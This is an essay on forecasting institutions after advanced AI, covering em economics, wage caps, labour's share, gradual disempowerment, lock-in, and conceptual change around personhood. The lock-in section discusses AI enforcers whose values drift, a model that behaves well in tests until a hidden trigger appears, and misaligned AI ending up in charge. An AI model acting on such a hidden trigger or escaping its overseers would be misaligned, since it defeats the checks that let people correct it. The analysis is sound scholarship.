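The economist Robin Hanson used this kind of reasoning to make a detailed forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer, and that making more copies is cheap. He calls each copy an "em", short for emulation, and uses mostly standard economics to work out what society would look like.

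Supply and demand set wages. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em, and ems earn $5 an hour. Anyone with permission to copy a skilled em can make a $4 profit each hour by running another one. People will keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $1. Ems would therefore earn roughly what it costs to run them, even if the economy were extremely rich.

Hanson reasons about cities and firms in a similar way. Many ems would run much faster than human brains. To an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a communication delay of a twentieth of a second feels like 50 seconds. Ems who work together need their hardware close together to avoid such delays, so Hanson expects a few very dense cities that spend heavily on cooling. A manager who runs faster than the staff can supervise more of them, which favours larger organisations.

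This method lets readers trace each conclusion back to an assumption they can dispute. For example, the wage result depends on almost unrestricted copying. If a government licensed each new em and issued few licences, the wage could stay at $5. Economics is much less useful for deciding whether each copy should get a vote.

Ems do not exist, and today's AI is made by training on data, not by scanning brains. The wage argument still applies because it depends on workers being cheap to copy, not on how they were made. The details about cities and firms are less certain, since they depend on ems having human minds that need to talk to one another. Hanson also thinks growth would be so fast that the age of em might last only a year or two in calendar years. Even if he is right, his book may describe very little of the century in which that age occurs.

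### The wage cap and what breaks it

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work equally well for $2. An employer has no reason to pay anyone more than about $2 for that hour. If the machine's cost falls by 30% a year, after ten years it is $2 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 6 cents. A ten-hour day at that wage would pay about 60 cents, so in practice people would stop doing the job for money. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also conclude in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that workers in fully automatable jobs will earn only what it costs a machine to do the same tasks.

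The result doesn't depend much on how fast costs fall. Even if they fell by only 10% a year, the cap would reach 6 cents in about 34 years, long before 2150. Whether the argument applies at all matters more, and it can fail in at least four ways.

Scarce computing power could keep wages above the cost of running a machine that does the same work. Running the machine may cost $2 an hour, but if there aren't enough machines and each could earn $50 an hour designing drugs, nobody will rent one out for less than $50. A bookkeeper's wage is then capped at $50 an hour, the price of renting a machine instead. This protection lasts only while machines are scarce, and high rents encourage companies to build more of them. But there may be physical limits to how many they can build. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) notes that energy, land, minerals and computing infrastructure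 could all stay scarce after AGI. People also need land and energy, so this scarcity might raise both their wages and their living costs.

The cap also fails when a job includes something machines can't do. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and customers will pay $300 for it. If machines do nine of the hours at $2 each, they cost $18, which leaves up to $282 for the hour that still needs a person. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to rise significantly for people who do such "weak link" tasks. But wages in a single trade may not rise, because if thousands of people have lost their other work and can all do the remaining hour, they will bid its price down.

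Laws can also protect jobs. In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol, and its petrol stations kept employing attendants for decades after stations elsewhere had stopped. Such a law is easy to keep because a driver in the middle of New Jersey won't go to another state to save a few cents. Competition puts much more pressure on a law that makes exporters employ people for work their foreign rivals automate, because the exporters would lose sales. There may still be strong demand for protective laws. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare payments have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populism, which suggests that money alone doesn't make up for what they have lost.

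Finally, some customers may prefer to be served by a person. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the 1990s, but people still pay to watch human players. If people always spent even 10% of their income on services from other people, workers would receive at least 10% of all income, no matter how cheap machines became. In an economy 100 times as large as today's, that would be ten times today's output. But the preference may not last for centuries, since people who grow up with AI teachers and nurses may not share it.

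### Labour's share of income

Growiec and colleagues use a simple model to ask what happens to the whole economy. Output depends on physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and on cognitive work, which people and AI software both supply. The model combines human work H and AI work A into one total, S:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight given to human work, and ω (omega) measures how easily AI can replace people. When ω is below zero, people and AI need each other, as a surgeon and a scanner do, and when it is above zero, AI can do the work alone. If each is paid according to what it contributes, total pay for human work divided by total pay for AI is β/(1 − β) × (H/A)^ω.

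People's share of the pay for cognitive work depends heavily on ω. Suppose β is one half and there is 100 times as much AI work as human work. People get 99% of the pay if ω is −1, because their work is the scarce input, but 9% if ω is 0.5. When AI work grows to 10,000 times human work, their share rises to 99.99% in the first case and falls to 1% in the second.

Growiec and colleagues derive long-run results for three scenarios. If AI remains a tool, labour and physical capital each keep a stable share of total income. The same happens if AI fully automates some essential tasks but others still need people, though AI's owners may do very well for a while. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share goes to zero and capital's goes to one. AI software's share shrinks to zero in all three scenarios. Under full automation, this happens because owners can run software on all available hardware,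 so hardware becomes the bottleneck.

The last few per cent of work matter so much because, in the model, an economy that automates 95% of its essential tasks eventually divides income in much the same way as one where AI is only a tool, while complete automation leads to a very different division. The model deliberately leaves out people's preferences, but a lasting demand for human service would act like a task that machines can't do, so income would still be divided as it is under incomplete automation.

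Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls towards zero. If the share drops from 60% to 1% while output grows a hundredfold, total pay rises by two-thirds, but if the share drops to 0.1%, total pay falls to a sixth of what it was. A forecaster can't tell from the model's long-run result which of these to expect at any given date.

The evidence so far can't settle which scenario we are in. *What is Work For?* cites research showing that earlier technological progress also reduced labour's share, but people remained necessary throughout, so those declines are weak evidence about the effects of full automation. Ruan reviews studies of AI itself and finds mixed results. In one, exposure to AI in Europe is associated with growing employment. Another finds that AI adoption reduced employment in parts of the United States, and a third that chatbots had little effect on earnings or hours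 in their first years. She also describes models in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. Their conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about which tasks AI can take over.

### Why states serve their citizens

If wages disappear, so do taxes on wages, which may change how governments behave. A government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to work. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence is a large part of why states serve their citizens. In *Position*, a version of the paper for a machine-learning conference, they make the stronger claim that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part.

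In their argument, firms and ministries replace staff with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that hold back fall behind. More and more of the state's revenue comes from companies that own machines. Strikes and tax revolts lose their force, since the state can manage without these citizens' work or taxes. Each replacement looks sensible at the time, but together they leave the government with much less reason to care what its citizens want, even if no AI rebels or seeks power.

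*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the gradual disempowerment argument assumes institutions today serve people well enough to correct mistakes when people complain. Where that isn't true, people have less influence to lose. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose equally, but it doesn't show that the mechanism fails where institutions work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If mass unemployment led to unrest, or left companies with too few customers, investment in AI might fall before people had lost much power.

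Another difficulty is that states already support many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do no paid work but receive a large part of public spending in rich countries. Two reasons are that they can vote and that workers expect to become pensioners themselves. If nobody worked, the second reason would disappear, but people might still be able to vote.

Supporting people would also become cheaper relative to the economy. Suppose output grows a hundredfold and a government wants to give everyone today's average standard of living. If prices stay roughly the same, that costs 1% of output. A rival state that abandoned its citizens would save only that 1%, hardly a decisive advantage in a war or a trade dispute. So competition wouldn't force states to neglect people, at least while the cost of feeding and housing them stayed low. Rulers would still lose one strong reason to look after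 people, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and they might or might not have others.

Oil states give some idea of what could happen under full automation. Kuwait and Qatar get most of their public revenue from oil and gas and depend little on taxing their citizens. They give those citizens generous benefits but limited political power. Norway also has a great deal of oil but remains a democracy with high taxes, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Even these governments, though, need people as officials, police and soldiers, and a fully automated state wouldn't.

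### One technology under two systems

The strongest objection to forecasting institutions from technology is that the same technology has supported very different ones. Heilbroner's example was the Soviet Union, which called itself socialist although its technical base was like that of old-fashioned capitalism. In some cases the technology was the same. In 1929 the Soviet government contracted with Ford for help building a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod, and the plant began by making versions of Ford's models. The planners of the Magnitogorsk steelworks modeled it on the one in Gary, Indiana.

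Inside the factory, both systems needed engineers, shift work, training and several layers of management. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Outside the factory, the systems differed enormously. In Detroit, shareholders owned the plant and sold cars for whatever customers would pay, while in Nizhny Novgorod the state owned the plant and planners decided how many cars it should make. A forecaster in 1920 with perfect knowledge of the assembly line could have predicted the managers in both countries but not who would own the factories.

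A determinist can reply that the Soviet system eventually lost. Its growth slowed, it struggled to match American military spending, and in 1991 the country broke up. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to economic competition rather than political decisions in its last years. In China, the Communist Party began to introduce markets in 1978 and has kept its monopoly on power ever since. Competition seems to have put much more pressure on central planning than on one-party rule, presumably because planning made China poorer and one-party rule did not obviously do so.

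The Soviet case also shows that competition can take a long time to remove an institution, since central planning lasted for about 60 years against richer rivals. If AI keeps changing what is cheap every decade or two, competition might never finish removing the institutions suited to old costs before costs change again. A forecaster could then know which institutions would be under pressure in 2150 without knowing which would have disappeared.

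### What competition rules out

If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and firms and states still compete, some familiar institutions become very unlikely. Most adults couldn't support themselves by selling their labour. A pension or health system that depends on taxes on wages would need another source of money. Trade unions would lose their main source of power, the strike, and a large conscript army would no longer make a country strong. Firms that compete on price couldn't employ many people, though churches, families and clubs could still include as many as they liked.

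Ownership is much less constrained. Growiec and colleagues show that full automation is compatible with anything from extreme inequality to near equality. If nothing else changed, income would become about as unequal as ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient, which runs from zero when everyone has the same to one when a single person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. But a state could give every citizen an equal, unsellable stake in the country's capital, or tax capital income and divide the proceeds equally. Competition limits these choices too, since owners can move their capital to countries that tax it less. Growiec and colleagues therefore think such policies would work better with international coordination.

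Elections, courts, one-party rule and central planning all remain possible. Central planning failed in the twentieth century partly because planners couldn't process enough information, and AI might change that. If some essential work still needs people, competition and costs rule out much less, and even wage labour could survive.

The measure of variance used earlier for parliaments shows that the constraint affects some institutions much more than others. Suppose full automation by 2150 has a 50% chance. A forecaster might give pensions funded by taxes on wages a 5% chance of surviving with full automation and a 70% chance without it. For competitive elections in today's democracies, the chances might be 50% and 65%. With these invented but not unreasonable numbers, learning whether full automation happens would remove about 45% of the variance in the pension forecast but only about 2%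 in the election forecast.

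## How early arrangements could become permanent

Even rulers who face little competition have so far failed to make their arrangements permanent, because they die, their officials change their minds or their subjects rebel. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to make Egypt worship only the Aten, the disc of the sun, and gave monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

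*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) mentions that the pharaoh Akhenaten might have made his changes last if he had known how. It argues that AGI would make this possible. People could store a goal without error, build AI that keeps serving it, and give that AI so much power that nobody could stop it. The resulting institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper mostly argues that this is feasible, and says only a little about whether anyone would do it.

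### What counts as lock-in

On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. Another is many independent groups leaving for the stars in different directions, which would make disunity permanent because no government could ever unite them again.

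The probabilities in this definition are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, though this observer still couldn't predict things like the weather. When Finnveden and colleagues say an institution has a 50% chance of being very stable, they mean there is a 50% chance that this observer would expect it to last. So lock-in could happen without anyone alive at the time noticing.

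The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in differently, as a state in which key features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. Applying this definition requires deciding who counts as able to change them. Suppose an AI runs a country and could repeal the constitution at any time, but its makers designed it never to want to. It is unclear whether repeal is possible, but it is certainly improbable, and a forecaster needs to know only that. The probability definition also has a drawback, which the paper proposing it acknowledges. It treats a dictator who permanently imposes his first ideas the same way as a society that has deliberated for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, but would still listen to a new argument.

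In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks this is the best available definition of lock-in, but he finds the term awkward. No sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects, and a locked-in world may keep changing. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI, its government might look very different a thousand years later, but the far future could still depend on which country had become dominant.

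Founders could also lock in only part of a system. For instance, they could protect a constitution against everything except a popular vote. A forecaster would then know that there would be elections in the year 3000, but not who would win them.

### Storing the rules

Finnveden and colleagues assume AGI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument doesn't require anything more capable. To make an institution permanent, its founders must first record what it is for, and written documents do this badly. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they think about a new technology. With AGI, founders could store a mind instead, perhaps an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them. This could preserve quite complicated aims, such as keeping government democratic, banning certain weapons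 or honouring a particular religion.

Copying errors are the obvious worry over such long periods. In *AGI and lock in*, an online discussion of the work, a reader asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) safe for a billion years. A co-author replied that each bit in ordinary computer memory has a probability p of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on a given day. If a computer stores three copies of every bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day, an error survives only if two copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3p². With five copies, three have to flip, and the probability is about 10p³.

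| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | The petabyte contains more than a million errors |
| 5 | The whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of being intact |

Earthquakes and careless staff can destroy a whole site, so the institution would also need backups. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and staff replace the loss within a day, the chance that all five lose their data on the same day in a billion years is about 0.04%. Five copies at each of five sites would take up 25 petabytes.

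The same reader then asked whether a civilisation that spent 96% of its storage on spare copies would fall behind its competitors. The author replied that it might if it did this with all its data, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take few resources.

The calculation depends on errors being independent and on a working civilisation supplying electricity and replacing old hardware for a billion years. If both conditions hold, copying errors are nearly a solved problem. It is much harder to be sure that the AI reading the files will keep doing what they require.

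### Keeping the enforcers loyal

In Forethought's scenario of an AGI that enforces a constitution, officials occasionally reload the original AGI to check on its successors. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Lock-in requires people to have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version of the problem would be enough. The AI can be roughly human-level. It can also be slow and expensive to check, because a government with no rivals could forbid anyone to use a faster and less reliable kind. Its values need only be close to the founders', since an AI that handled a few odd cases differently might still seem safer than relying on fifty generations of descendants. If people never solve even this version,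 Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI is more likely to end up in charge than people are to return to ordinary politics.

An AI that starts out loyal may not stay loyal, because it has to learn about the world to do its work, and learning might change what it wants. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, any of which experience can alter, and AGI's values may be too. That would make them harder for engineers to protect than goals stored in a separate file. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can shift.

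Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution can remain stable even if some of its AIs drift. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, present the relevant facts to each one differently, and let them discuss the question and vote. It could periodically reset the AIs that do routine jobs. AIs that need long experience could work under less experienced supervisors, who would be less likely to have drifted in the same direction. Testers could put copies through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

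Voting among copies of an AI works well against random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of having gone wrong, the chance that at least three of them have is under 1%. Voting does little against an error that all five would make. A reader raised this problem in *AGI and lock in*. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much happiness as possible, and one of its AIs finds what looks like a convincing argument for a more efficient method. The argument depends on a flaw in reasoning that all the AIs share, and the civilisation ends up producing something other than happiness without realising it.

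An author broadly agreed that this remains an open question for any civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values, but noted that such a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different minds review it. The author added that a civilisation wanting more certainty could forbid its AIs to do philosophy, but called this a bad idea. The reader replied that calling lock-in feasible isn't very informative if the only feasible method destroys 99% of what the future could be worth. The reader also doubted that a society could stop philosophy while continuing to develop technology, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

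Testing can also miss misbehaviour. An AI could behave perfectly until it saw the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Testers couldn't work out the factors, so they couldn't include them in a test, but the AI would recognise them at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising AIs whenever something so unprecedented appears.

They regard this step as less certain than the ones about storage and defence, and admit they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about lock-in in a society that few people would choose, one that stays on Earth and is willing to give up growth and new technology, since its AIs would have little to learn.

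### Defence from inside and outside

The last part of the argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested economic and military power, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up. It would then not face most of the threats that have brought down governments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Many other regimes fell when their own soldiers or police turned on them, which loyal AIs would not do.

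Natural disasters are a small risk that adds up over time. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of a roughly one in 10,000 chance per century of a natural catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently wrecks civilisation. At that rate, people would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years. AI would have a better chance, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AI running on nuclear power wouldn't need.

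In the extreme case, the institution would watch the population by assigning one loyal AI to each person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. For eight billion people, this comes to about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy then produced. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the annual cost would fall to about $3 trillion after 30 years, and AGI would probably make the world much richer in the meantime.

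They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for places it doesn't control. It might not need to censor anyone, because citizens who disagreed with it could not overthrow it. Their main uncertainty is about computer security. A hack that would do only local damage in a divided world might cripple a centralised one. Storing identical AIs in many places protects against earthquakes but not against hacking, since every copy would have the same weakness.

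The defence looks convincing if the institution's power is really uncontested. But the argument assumes that the most difficult political step, gaining that power, has already happened. No one has ever governed the whole world. Finnveden and colleagues reply that world government hasn't been technically possible for very long, so its absence so far is weak evidence that it won't happen. Their reply is fair, but it gives a forecaster little reason to expect a world government.

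### Several powers instead of one

*AGI and lock in* accepts that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, because a power that refused to adapt might lose to one that adapted. It says there is still a real chance that such rivalry would end in lock-in, either because the powers agree on a joint institution or because each becomes stable and can no longer threaten the others.

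Today a treaty lasts only as long as each side is willing to keep it. Two countries might both prefer to divide a disputed sea equally, but if one of them expects to be stronger in 20 years, the other has reason to fight now. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill suggests that both could build their military and police AIs to obey the treaty, so that neither government could break it. Each side would need to inspect the other's AIs and understand what they were built to do, which requires much better methods than exist today. With such methods, countries might well want treaties like this, though perhaps only for a limited time, because they would avoid the losses of war.

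Rivalry could also become harmless if defence were much easier than attack, because every country could then keep what it had. In the past, such an advantage has never lasted. Castles and trenches both favoured defenders until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill thinks a defensive advantage could last in space, where invading another star system may be extremely hard. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Each would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base.

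If so, whoever first divided up the star systems would decide who owned nearly everything. A first-come, first-served rule would give them to whichever groups were powerful at the time. An auction would favour the rich. A group that bought 60% of the star systems could still own them a million years later, apart from any it sold or gave away. Even a careful scheme for sharing them out could preserve its designers' mistakes.

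Finnveden and colleagues argue that an arrangement could hold across interstellar distances without central government, because each expedition could carry its own copy of the original values and an agreed procedure for settling differences if two colonies ever met. They are responding to the objection that communication would be too slow for anyone to govern from the centre, since a message takes over four years to reach the nearest star and around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

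That only helps if the copies are very reliable. Suppose there are 1,000 colonies and each has a 1% chance of drifting. The chance that none of them drifts is about 0.004%, and on average ten will. The other 990 can ignore them if defence beats attack, but if attack has the advantage, one aggressive colony might be enough to restart the competition that lock-in was supposed to end. Lock-in could also fail without conquest. Hanson has described a wave of colonisation in which groups vary and the fastest spreaders claim most of the territory, whatever their founders wanted.

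### Rulers who don't die and citizens who don't disagree

Lock-in might not need an AI that enforces a constitution. Forethought's essay lists other ways people could gain more lasting control, beginning with immortality. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

The evidence on how much a leader's death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. If so, a longer life alone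 would do little to keep them in power, and the copies in the army would matter much more.

People could also choose the values of those who come after them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs that people have designed, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences as well. A dictator whose citizens were all designed to approve of him wouldn't need secret police. Prevailing opinions could become fixed even without a dictator, if every generation made sure that the next agreed with it. But parents disagree with one another today, so if they all passed on their own views perfectly, their disagreements would become permanent.

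People may also be able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, and members of a political movement might pressure one another to do the same. The same technology could also make society less stable, because it would let people who enjoy novelty change faster. MacAskill's argument depends on people being unlikely to give up some preferences once they have them. Someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, will probably not reverse that choice, while someone who keeps experimenting might eventually make a similar one. Over time, more and more people could end up with fixed views. But this would affect institutions only if those people held power and kept it from more flexible rivals.

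New technology has often upset old arrangements, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism to spread. Such disruption would stop at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. MacAskill thinks AGI could bring most of those technologies within years or decades. But no one knows how far away maturity is, and if AGI begins a long series of upheavals, arrangements that form after the first may not survive the later ones.

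MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to hot glass, which people can still shape but which might cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim that history shows this pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity, and most of history does look like constant change. MacAskill replies in the later essay that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that past change is compatible with future stability. But friction stops a roulette ball, and society will settle only if something similar acts on it. The mechanisms he proposes are all still hypothetical.

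### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent by extending its hold on power in stages. Forethought's essay describes a hypothetical world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use those 20 to prepare for 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The essay gives no probabilities, so suppose the regime has a 95% chance of surviving each period. The table compares it with a regime that has a 5% chance of falling each decade.

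| Periods survived | Total years | Chance if each period is twice as long as the last | Chance at a constant 5% risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 150 | 81% | 46% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 70% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | About 10⁻²³ |

Both regimes are equally secure in their first decade, so an observer who watched only that decade couldn't tell them apart. Yet one has a better than even chance of lasting ten thousand years, and the other has almost none.

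For the chance of surviving each period to stay at 95%, the regime's yearly risk of ending must fall from about one in 200 in the first period to about one in 100,000 in the tenth, which is 5,120 years long. Political scientists find that regimes can become more secure as they establish themselves, a process they call consolidation, but no government has lasted 5,000 years. The result is also sensitive to the survival rate chosen. At 80% per period, the chance of surviving all ten drops to 11%.

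Even the first regime doesn't last forever. Its chance of surviving about a billion years is 25%, and that chance keeps falling afterward. To have a good chance of permanence, a regime has to keep reducing its risk per period as well as its risk per year. If the 5% risk halved with every period, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

Forecasters who doubt that a regime could reach escape velocity should still take the possibility into account. Someone who gives it only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of collapse, should give the regime about a 6% chance of lasting ten thousand years. Almost all of that 6% comes from the possibility of escape velocity.

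MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start such a process, because AGI could arrive within the lifetime of today's governments. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have started one, if the United States is first to build superintelligence and bases AI-enforced institutions on its liberal values. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the process to reflection instead of a regime. People who had secured a short time to think carefully about the future could use some of it to secure a longer one.

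### How likely it is, and whether it would be good

Many people would have reasons to try to make early arrangements permanent. MacAskill gives a long list of rulers who killed to protect their beliefs. Pope Innocent III, for example, began a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and within about 150 years Catharism had disappeared from Europe. These cases are good evidence that rulers want to suppress alternatives, but weaker evidence that suppression works for long, since the Catholic Church still lost much of Europe to Protestantism in the sixteenth century.

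Finnveden and colleagues also describe less sinister motives. People who have no idea what the future should look like might still want to guarantee good conditions for working it out, and nearly everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. If AI made technology and politics move much faster, people might also need far more stable institutions just to live out their normal lives in safety. Once those institutions existed, extending them for a few more centuries might take little extra effort.

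If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it won't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A chance of 0.1% a year gives 12% by 2150, 63% within a thousand years and over 99% within five thousand. The length of time involved is therefore a strong reason to expect a permanent state in the very far future, but not in the next century or two unless the yearly chance is much higher.

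Forethought's estimate that expected variance will fall by a third this century is MacAskill's judgement rather than a measurement, and it is consistent with different outcomes. Expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century and no change otherwise, or if a moderate narrowing of possible outcomes were certain. A planner might prepare quite differently for these two cases.

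Neither version shows whether lock-in would make the future better. In the online discussion *Surely “lock-in” implies stability and persistence?*, a contributor suggests that a large interstellar civilisation might last indefinitely while shifting unpredictably between good and bad conditions. Its founders would have had an enormous effect on the far future, but the expected value of that effect could be close to zero.

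MacAskill accepts that a lasting effect matters to his case only if it changes the expected value of the future, and he says the same of AI takeover. His clearest argument about whether an effect would make the future better or worse concerns dictatorship. He thinks people who seize power over the whole world are more likely than average to be cruel or psychopathic, and that a dictator who never has to answer critics is less likely to correct moral mistakes. This seems plausible, but the direction of the effect is much harder to guess for several of his other mechanisms. For example, rulers who lived for a thousand years might learn from their errors or become more stubborn.

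### What lock-in gives a forecaster today

Suppose ten constitutions each have a 10% chance of governing the world in 2300. A lock-in event then raises one constitution's chance to 91% and lowers the others to 1% each. Forecasting is easy after the event, but someone who is certain beforehand that it will happen, and has no idea which constitution will win, still has to give each of them 10%.

Expecting lock-in can help a forecaster estimate how closely one future date will resemble another. Suppose a constitution in force in 2150 would have a 95% chance of still being in force in 2300 if lock-in had happened by 2150, and a 20% chance if it hadn't. A forecaster who gives lock-in by 2150 a 50% chance should put the overall chance at about 58%. That forecaster can think it more likely than not that 2300 will be governed much like 2150, without being able to describe how either will be governed.

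The possibility of lock-in also changes which present-day facts are worth knowing. Which governments or companies control the most capable AI in 2040 hardly matters to a forecast for 2300 if institutions keep changing, but it could matter more than anything else if lock-in is likely soon afterwards, because those groups would have the best chance of choosing what becomes permanent. A forecaster could then rule out constitutions that no likely leader would support. However, there are now several possible leaders, and most haven't said what they would want to make permanent, or may not have thought about it.

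## How AI puts pressure on concepts such as person, vote and work

Even a constitution that lasted a thousand years would settle little if its terms no longer applied clearly. Suppose its AI guardians have to guarantee every person an equal vote. If minds can be copied, the guardians must decide whether a copy is a person, a question the founders may never have considered. Forecasting elections in 2300 therefore depends partly on forecasting what people will mean by "person" and "vote".

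Many concepts combine features that have always occurred together. Until the 1980s, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother, so nobody had to ask whether birth or genetics made her the mother. With egg donation and surrogacy, these could be two different women, and lawmakers and courts had to choose between them. Under English law, the mother is the woman who carries the child. In 1993, California's Supreme Court ruled in favour of a woman who had supplied the egg and intended to raise the child.

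When a technology separates features that used to occur together, people can stretch the concept that covered them, split it or drop it. They have stretched "signature" to cover a click on a screen, and doctors have split "mother" into genetic and gestational mothers. Parliament dropped the "deodand" from English law in 1846. A deodand was an object that had caused someone's death, and its owner had to forfeit it or pay for it. Railways had made such deaths more common, and juries had begun to make owners pay large sums for locomotives.

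### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Philosophers call this kind of trouble conceptual disruption. The chapter *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) distinguishes three types, including conceptual gaps and conceptual overlaps. In a conceptual gap, people have no suitable concept for something new. If doctors could grow a baby in an artificial womb, "birth" wouldn't quite describe taking it out, because a birth involves two living beings. In a conceptual overlap, several concepts seem to fit. A social robot can strike people as both animate and inanimate.

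In a conceptual misalignment, a concept seems to fit, but using it works against values people hold on reflection. For example, in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI. A group of AI ethicists objected to the attribution of agency to software in the letter, because accountability belongs to the people who build it. Misalignments are the hardest type to forecast, because everyone can keep using the word without noticing a problem, and people with different values will disagree about whether there is one.

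*What is conceptual disruption?* gives a rival account, which defines disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of concepts. It can affect one concept, a cluster of them or a whole conceptual scheme, and it can be mild or severe. For a forecaster, the scale probably matters more than the type. Telescopes revealed so many objects similar to Pluto that astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 to exclude Pluto and all of them, but little changed outside astronomy. A new definition of "person" would affect laws on murder, marriage, property and elections.

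The same technology can also disrupt one culture's concepts but not another's. Hopster points out that a robot seeming half alive poses little problem for a community that already attributes agency to objects. A forecast about concepts therefore has to specify whose concepts it covers.

Concepts usually come under pressure as part of a wider change in morals. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) builds on John Danaher and Henrik Sætra's list of ways technology changes morals. Technology gives people new options and makes some choices easier or harder. It creates new relationships, changes what people expect of one another and shifts power between them. It also changes how they see a situation, for example by giving them new information or metaphors.

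Contraception shows how a change in the risks of an act can affect moral views of it. By some estimates, a sexually active woman not using contraception had at least an 85% chance of becoming pregnant within a year, and effective methods cut this to under 5%. Sex before marriage became much less risky, and in many countries most people stopped condemning it. Hopster adds that concepts such as chastity lost their usefulness, while people came to judge relationships more by trust and openness.

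The direction of a technology's effect is often harder to predict. Washing machines made laundry much quicker. Some researchers think this helped women take jobs outside the home, while others think households began to expect cleaner clothes, so women did as much housework as before.

### A person who can be copied

So far, every person has had one body, one set of memories and one unbroken life from birth to death. A digital mind might have none of these. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses the term for AI systems and brain emulations that might have experiences or interests of their own. It lists many claims about how people could live alongside such minds, though Bostrom and Shulman say they aren't ready to endorse them confidently. One claim is that a person could survive as an emulation, much as people survive a coma.

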